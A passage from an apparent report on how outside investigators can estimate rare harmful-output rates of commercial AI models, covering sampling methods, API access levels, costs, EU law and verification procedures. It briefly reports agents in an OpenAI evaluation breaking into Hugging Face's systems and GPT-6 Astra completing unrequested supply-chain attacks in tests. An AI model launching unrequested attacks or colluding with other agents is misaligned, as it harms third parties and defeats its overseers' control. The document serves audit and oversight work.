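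- **The method.** For importance sampling, this includes how the investigator built the proposal model. For splitting, it includes the grouping rule and the resampling points. The report should count the samples used for tuning and list any settings that the investigator tried and dropped.
- **Every run.** An average of ten runs can hide nine zeros and one very high estimate, so the report should list all ten results.
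- **The samples.** Each one needs its text, its verdict and its weight, with the log-probabilities under both models if there was a proposal model. If the texts are too dangerous to publish, the investigator can give them to a trusted reviewer.
- **The ordinary samples.** The report should give the number of outputs drawn directly from the target model and the number of failures among them.

With this information, anyone can recompute an importance sampling estimate as

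$$\hat Q = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if output $i$ is a confirmed failure and 0 otherwise. For Weighted Ensemble, the weights already add up to one, so the division by $n$ drops out. A reader who disagrees with a verdict can change that $v_i$ and see how much the failure rate moves.

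## What investigators can do through an API, and what access they have obtained

Investigators usually study a commercial model through the provider's API, without access to the weights. The API takes a context and returns text, perhaps with a few numbers attached. The estimation methods they can use depend on what else the API accepts and returns.

### Levels of access

| Access | What the investigator can do | Methods it adds |
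|---|---|---|
| Text only | Send a context and read the reply | Repeated sampling, trend fitting across queries |
| Continuing a chosen opening | Write the start of a reply and let the model finish it | Splitting and Markov chain methods, guided by a score |
| Log-probabilities of the model's own top tokens | See how likely the leading candidates were at each position | Exact probabilities for very short answers and for the opening word |
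| Log-probabilities of a supplied text | Submit any reply and get its probability | Exact scoring, likelihood ratios, importance sampling with a reworded prompt or an outside model |
| Activations | Read or change the model's internal numbers | Splitting guided by activations, activation extrapolation, steered proposal models |
| Full weights | Run, inspect and change the model | Trained proposal models, blends of two models, control over sampling settings and rounding |

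An API can offer one of these features without the ones above it. In 2025, for example, Anthropic's API let customers write the start of Claude's reply but did not return log-probabilities. Google's Gemini API returned them for some models.

An investigator who sees only a model's text can measure the failure rates of many queries by sampling and fit a line to the highest rates. They cannot fit a line between a safe and an unsafe model, because that requires mixing the two models' logits at every token.

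Splitting needs an API that can continue a partial reply, and it costs more per reply than ordinary sampling. Suppose an investigator runs 1,000 replies of 300 tokens each, with a 200-token context, and stops every 50 tokens to copy the promising ones. That takes 6,000 calls, each resending the context and any partial reply, for a total of about 1.95 million input tokens, compared with 200,000 for 1,000 uninterrupted replies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the product page for the company's flagship model, lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those prices, the splitting run would cost about $35 and the ordinary one $17.

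Splitting also works less well without activations. On three harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, Liu and colleagues' average estimates were off by 32%, 46% and 61% when they grouped partial replies by the judge's score alone, and by 14%, 16% and 26% when they also used activations. They suggest that an outsider could use a separate open model to turn the partial replies into lists of numbers, then group replies with similar lists. This would leave the estimate unbiased, but nobody knows yet how much it would reduce the variance.

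Dorman and colleagues write that researchers could run their Markov chain method through standard APIs. That seems too optimistic for chatbots, because the API must also let the investigator choose how the model's response begins.

### What a few log-probabilities add

When a model's answer is short, an API that returns the log-probabilities of even a few of the most likely tokens can replace a huge number of samples. Suppose a bank uses a model that replies only "approve" or "reject", and the probability of the wrong answer for one application is 1 in 10,000. If the wrong answer is on the list, one call gives that probability. Estimating it to within 10% by counting wrong answers would take about a million calls. If the wrong answer isn't on the list, the investigator still learns that it is no more likely than the last token listed.

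For long replies, log-probabilities are most useful when the investigator can also choose the opening. In the dog-poisoning example, the model may refuse on every run, but the list for the first position still shows "Sure" with a probability of 0.02. Suppose the model fails once in 10,000 replies and every failure starts with "Sure". Then one in 200 replies that start with "Sure" is a failure. The investigator can begin every reply with "Sure", measure the fraction that fail, and multiply it by 0.02 to estimate the overall failure rate. This takes about 20,000 runs for a 10% error, compared with a million for ordinary sampling.

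The investigator should do the same for the other openings on the list, since some failures may start differently. This still leaves out openings that aren't on the list. If the listed tokens have a total probability of 0.9995, all other openings together can add at most 0.0005 to the failure rate, which is five times the rate in this example.

Investigators can do importance sampling without the model's weights if an API returns the probability of text they supply. They can use the target model as its own proposal model by adding an instruction that makes the failure more common, then use the API to get each reply's probability with and without that instruction.

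An open model from another developer can also serve as the proposal, but the two models' probabilities will differ far more. If the log of their probability ratio has a standard deviation of 0.5 per token, and the tokens are independent, the effective share of the failures is about 29% after five tokens and about four in a million after 50. The outside model should therefore generate only the first few words. The two models may also split text into different tokens, in which case the investigator has to compare probabilities of strings instead of token sequences.

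If an API returns the most likely next tokens with their probabilities and lets the caller supply the start of the reply, a program can compute the probability of a given text one token at a time. For each position, it submits the preceding text and finds the next token's probability in the returned list. A 200-token reply takes 200 calls. If any token is missing from its list, the method gives only an upper limit on the text's probability. Researchers have sometimes used indirect methods to infer probabilities that an API restricts.

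Angell and colleagues build their proposal model by changing activations, which none of these features allow. They leave it to future work to find proposals that need only a chosen opening and the model's output probabilities.

### What OpenAI's API offers

OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, as of 25 November 2026, requires customers to omit the temperature, top-p and log-probability settings whenever the model reasons before it answers. Customers can't turn reasoning off on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so outside investigators of OpenAI's flagship get text without log-probabilities and can't control the temperature.

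Customers can request log-probabilities from GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna only when the models run without reasoning, and the figures describe the model only in that mode. GPT-6.1 Terra uses medium reasoning by default. If a harmful reply came from a product that used that setting, the probability of the same words without reasoning could be much higher or lower than with it.

As of 4 October 2026, OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a technical reference for one of the company's two main ways to request text, describes log-probabilities for the tokens that the model writes and for up to 20 likely candidates at each position. It lists no setting for scoring text that the customer supplies or for continuing a partial reply. It does list a seed, which is meant to make repeated requests return the same result, but OpenAI has deprecated it and doesn't guarantee identical answers.

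The reference also describes a system fingerprint, a code that customers can monitor to detect changes to OpenAI's servers. An investigator should save it with each reply. If it changes halfway through a run of 100,000 samples, the two halves may come from slightly different systems, so it makes sense to compare their failure rates before combining the samples.

A documented feature may not work on a given day. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reported that requests for log-probabilities from GPT-5.2 had started returning server errors. Another user then tested four models. All of them returned log-probabilities for the tokens they wrote, but three (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4) gave errors when asked for two or more candidates per position. A third user later found that GPT-5.4 worked with 20 candidates but GPT-5.4-mini failed.

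One participant in the thread also wrote that OpenAI's API had earlier rejected any top-p value other than 0.98 for these models, and suspected that it might now accept other values but ignore them. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this in the thread. If the API does ignore them, a failure that starts with one of the least likely tokens would never appear, no matter how many times the customer ran the prompt.

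Providers also retire models. According to OpenAI's October list, the version of GPT-5 dated 7 August 2025 is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, 16 months later. The list includes a dated version of GPT-5.5 from April 2026, but only the general name for GPT-6 Astra. A dated name helps an investigator show that the samples came from the version that caused the harm.

OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's policy on retiring models, allows much shorter notice for preview models, such as two weeks. OpenAI may also retire any model sooner than planned because of safety or compliance concerns. A serious incident could raise such a concern, so outsiders may lose access to a model just when they want to study it. Some developers can arrange dedicated capacity after the shutdown date. An investigator who expects a dispute should ask for this early, or at least ask the company to keep the weights,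 system prompt and filter settings from the time of the incident.

### What one estimate costs

If a model fails in 1 in 10,000 replies to a single context, an outsider who has only text needs about a million runs to estimate the failure rate with a 10% error, or 40,000 with a 50% error. With a 200-token context and 300-token replies, a million runs cost $17,000 at GPT-6 Astra's listed prices. If the model also writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning per run and the provider charges for them as output, the cost rises to $67,000.

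Someone with the weights of a similar model could use importance sampling. The table below assumes 500 samples for the estimate, based on Angell and colleagues' results, and about 10,000 for building the proposal model, as in Liu and colleagues' test on one prompt.

| | Text only | Full weights |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 1 million (10% error) or 40,000 (50% error) | About 500, plus perhaps 10,000 to build the proposal model |
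| Generating the text | $17,000 or $680, and about four times as much with reasoning | Less than $400 if the tokens cost the same |
| Automatic judging | About $6,500 or $260 | About $70 |
| Outputs for people to read | About 1,100 or 44 | About 150, plus a check of the tuning samples |
| Equipment | A laptop | One graphics card for a small model, several servers' worth for a large one |
| Skills | A short script, basic statistics and a good definition of failure | The same, plus experience with running, scoring and steering models |

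The judging costs assume that the judge reads 600 tokens and writes ten per reply, at the same prices. A small open-weight judge would cost far less. The number of outputs to read assumes that the judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless replies and that the proposal model fails 30% of the time. One person spending two minutes on each output would need about 37 hours to read 1,100.

The importance sampling estimate can be far too low if the proposal model misses a common kind of failure, so the two columns may not be equally precise. Checking that estimate against 30,000 ordinary samples would add about $500 at the same prices.

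Equipment can be the largest expense for an investigator who has the weights. A model with 405 billion weights, such as Llama 3.1 405B, takes up about 810 gigabytes in a 16-bit format. Ten graphics cards with 80 gigabytes each could not hold it, even before counting the memory needed to process text. An investigator can rent such machines, but also needs someone who can reproduce the deployed system's chat format and sampling settings. For a single context with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a well-funded outsider might reasonably prefer to pay for a million API calls.

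Estimating a one-in-a-million failure rate with the same 10% error would cost an outsider $1.7 million without reasoning and $6.7 million with it, and people would have to read about 100,000 flagged replies. For failures this rare, an outsider who sees only text can usually set only an upper limit on the rate.

Many investigations don't need such a precise figure, though. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 replies with no failures, which cost about $51 without reasoning and $201 with it.

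A developer has far more computing power than any of these methods need. Dorman and colleagues generated around a billion tokens for their estimates on a small model. Google's reported total for its Gemini models is about a million billion tokens a month, and they conclude that the same work on Gemini would take about one second of that capacity, though division gives nearly three seconds. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, a billion output tokens would cost a customer $50,000.

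The provider's rules may also restrict an outsider. OpenAI asks companies that build on its API to send a stable identifier for each user, which helps it detect people who may be violating its usage policies. An account that sends the same request for poisoning instructions 40,000 times would look like an attacker's, so an investigator should get written permission before starting.

### What sampling through the API measures

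Samples from an API come from the system the company runs, including its rounding, filters and routing between models. An investigator can therefore measure how often that system gives a harmful answer without reconstructing these parts or knowing they exist.

The API may differ from the product that caused the incident. A chat app usually adds its own system prompt, memory and tools, which a request through the API lacks. Customers can also choose some of the filters. For example, OpenAI lets customers choose whether a moderation model scores a reply or blocks it, so two companies that use the same model can have different failure rates.

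A company that learns about a harmful reply may change its system prompt or add a filter within hours. Samples drawn a week later would then come from the changed system, so a low rate of harmful replies in them is weak evidence of the rate on the day of the incident.

The API returns the combined output of the model and the systems around it, so it is hard to tell which of them caused a result. If 20,000 calls produce one failure, the model may fail that rarely, or it may fail much more often while a filter blocks most of its harmful replies. These cases need different fixes, because in the second, anyone who got around the filter would get failures at the higher rate.

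An investigator with both the weights and API access can check whether something outside the weights, such as a filter, is blocking failures. If the weights give a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 but 20,000 API calls produce one failure instead of the expected 20, a filter is probably blocking failures, or the investigator's reconstruction is wrong. Running the filter on failures generated from the weights would show which explanation is right.

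### What outside investigators have received

Researchers have developed most of these methods on open-weight models, which they could study without permission. The UK government's AI Security Institute awarded a grant for one of these studies, by Angell and colleagues. Studies of closed models have had either less access or closer ties to the developer. Eshra and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 using only the text of their replies. Jones and colleagues, who computed probabilities for Claude models, included staff of Anthropic, which makes them.

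Investigators of real incidents have mainly received records and the chance to run tests. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the incident in August. METR reported on the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

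That share, about 58%, can't be used as a failure rate for other runs. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, so one agent's decision could influence hundreds of others. The whole event is therefore closer to a single sample for estimating how often such an attack begins. A better estimate would require many reruns of the full evaluation in a safe simulation, or a splitting method that copies the state of the whole group when an attack looks more likely.

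The AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. The Next Web (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* that the model completed an attack nobody had requested in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. At a rate of 29.2%, 100 runs give a relative error of about 16%, so access to log-probabilities would have added little. Switching off the filters mattered more, because it let the testers measure the model itself. The result doesn't show how often customers would see such an attack with the filters on.

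In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to match this. These evaluators could in principle do everything that a developer's own staff can. To estimate rare failures, they would need permission to run the deployed version of a model, score texts with it and build less safe variants. Being allowed only to attend meetings and read test results would be much less useful.

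### What EU law allows

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a legal route to access by letting it evaluate general-purpose AI models, the broad kind of model that powers chatbots. The Commission may do this to check whether a provider complies with the Act, when the information it has requested isn't sufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale harms from the most capable models. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluations.

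For an evaluation, the Commission may request access through an API or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Article doesn't mention weights, log-probabilities or activations by name. The wording seems broad enough to cover them, but a provider could argue that an API is sufficient, and the Commission would then have to explain why it needs more. Comparing the number of runs each method needs could help it do so. The provider would have a good argument for a failure rate of 1 in 100, but for a rate of 1 in a million, the Commission could show that estimating it from text alone would take 100 million runs per context.

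Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider that refuses such access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Only the Commission can demand access under Article 92. A person harmed by a chatbot's reply who wanted a probability calculated would have to ask a court to order disclosure under the ordinary rules of evidence.

### Developers' objections

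Developers have serious reasons not to hand out weights. A stolen copy can't be recalled, and whoever has it can remove the safety training and run the model without any filter. Weights are also among a company's most valuable secrets. Importance sampling adds another risk, because the investigator builds a version of the model that causes harm more often. That version and its outputs need at least as much protection as the original.

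Log-probabilities are less sensitive, but they give a competitor more information about a model's predictions than text does, which can help in training a copy. Investigators may also need logs of real conversations, which contain users' private information.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only send queries and read outputs miss too much. With access to weights and activations, auditors can mount stronger attacks, interpret what the model does internally and fine-tune it. The paper also calls for giving auditors information such as documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. To address concerns that this access would be a security risk, it proposes technical, physical and legal safeguards that would let auditors examine a model without taking a copy of it.

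The research on rare failures supports part of this argument, because estimating the rate of a very rare failure from text alone takes an enormous number of samples. But it doesn't show that every audit needs weights. Angell and colleagues' 10,000-answer experiment used only text and found harmful answers that single tests had missed. Casper and colleagues also ask auditors to state what access they had. This matters a great deal for failure rates, because finding no failures in 300 API calls is a very different result from finding none in an importance sampling study.

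The security objection is strongest against sending a copy of the weights to an outsider's computers, and much weaker against a temporary service that scores texts for one approved investigator. A study might need scores for only a few thousand replies, and a competitor would learn very little from these compared with the billions of tokens that a provider sells to customers. The developer could limit the number of requests, log them all and return one total score per reply instead of a score for every token. If the service also generated text from openings that the investigator chose, the investigator could use most of the methods that don't require activations.

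### Letting the developer compute and an outsider check

The developer can also run the calculation itself, provided that an outsider can check the result. A workable procedure might be:

1. The developer publishes a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code that would change if anyone altered them.
2. The investigator sets the context, the definition of failure, the method and the number of samples.
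3. The investigator also chooses the random seed, so the developer can't repeat the run until it gets a result it likes.
4. The developer runs the program and hands over every output with its log-probabilities, including the outputs that the judge passed.
5. The investigator reads the flagged outputs, recalculates the estimate, and picks some outputs at random for the developer to score again in front of a witness.
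6. The investigator draws ordinary samples through the public API and compares them with the claimed rate.

An investigator can detect a large understatement of a failure rate with relatively few ordinary samples. If the developer reports a rate of 1 in 100,000 but the true rate is 1 in 1,000, an investigator who makes 3,000 API calls has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the reported rate were correct, that chance would be only 3%. If the developer reports 1 in a million and the true rate is 1 in 100,000, the same 95% chance takes about 300,000 calls, which would cost roughly $5,100 at GPT-6 Astra's prices without reasoning. Filters in the public system would hide some failures, so the investigator has to account for them or ask for a version without them.

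The investigator could also have the developer run the same program on an open-weight model with a planted failure. A wrong answer would reveal a fault in the method, but even if the answer were right, the developer might still have changed the results for its own model.

An investigator can do more with supervised access on the developer's premises. The investigator brings a program, runs it on a computer with no outside connection, and leaves with the estimates and a list of log-probabilities. The weights stay on the premises, and the developer can check the files for secrets before releasing them. The investigator can also change the plan after seeing the first results, for example if the failures include a story and the proposal model almost never writes stories. With a fixed program that the developer runs, each such change requires another negotiation.

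This arrangement still leaves the developer with some control. Its staff can see which failures the investigator is looking for, and they may object to releasing embarrassing outputs as well as secret ones. The two sides should therefore agree in advance on who settles such disputes. The investigator also has to establish that the model on the isolated computer is the one customers used. A hash proves this only if the developer recorded it at the time of the incident. Without that record, the investigator can send the same few hundred contexts to both systems and compare how often particular answers appear. A large difference would show that the systems differ, but this test would miss a difference limited to a rare failure.
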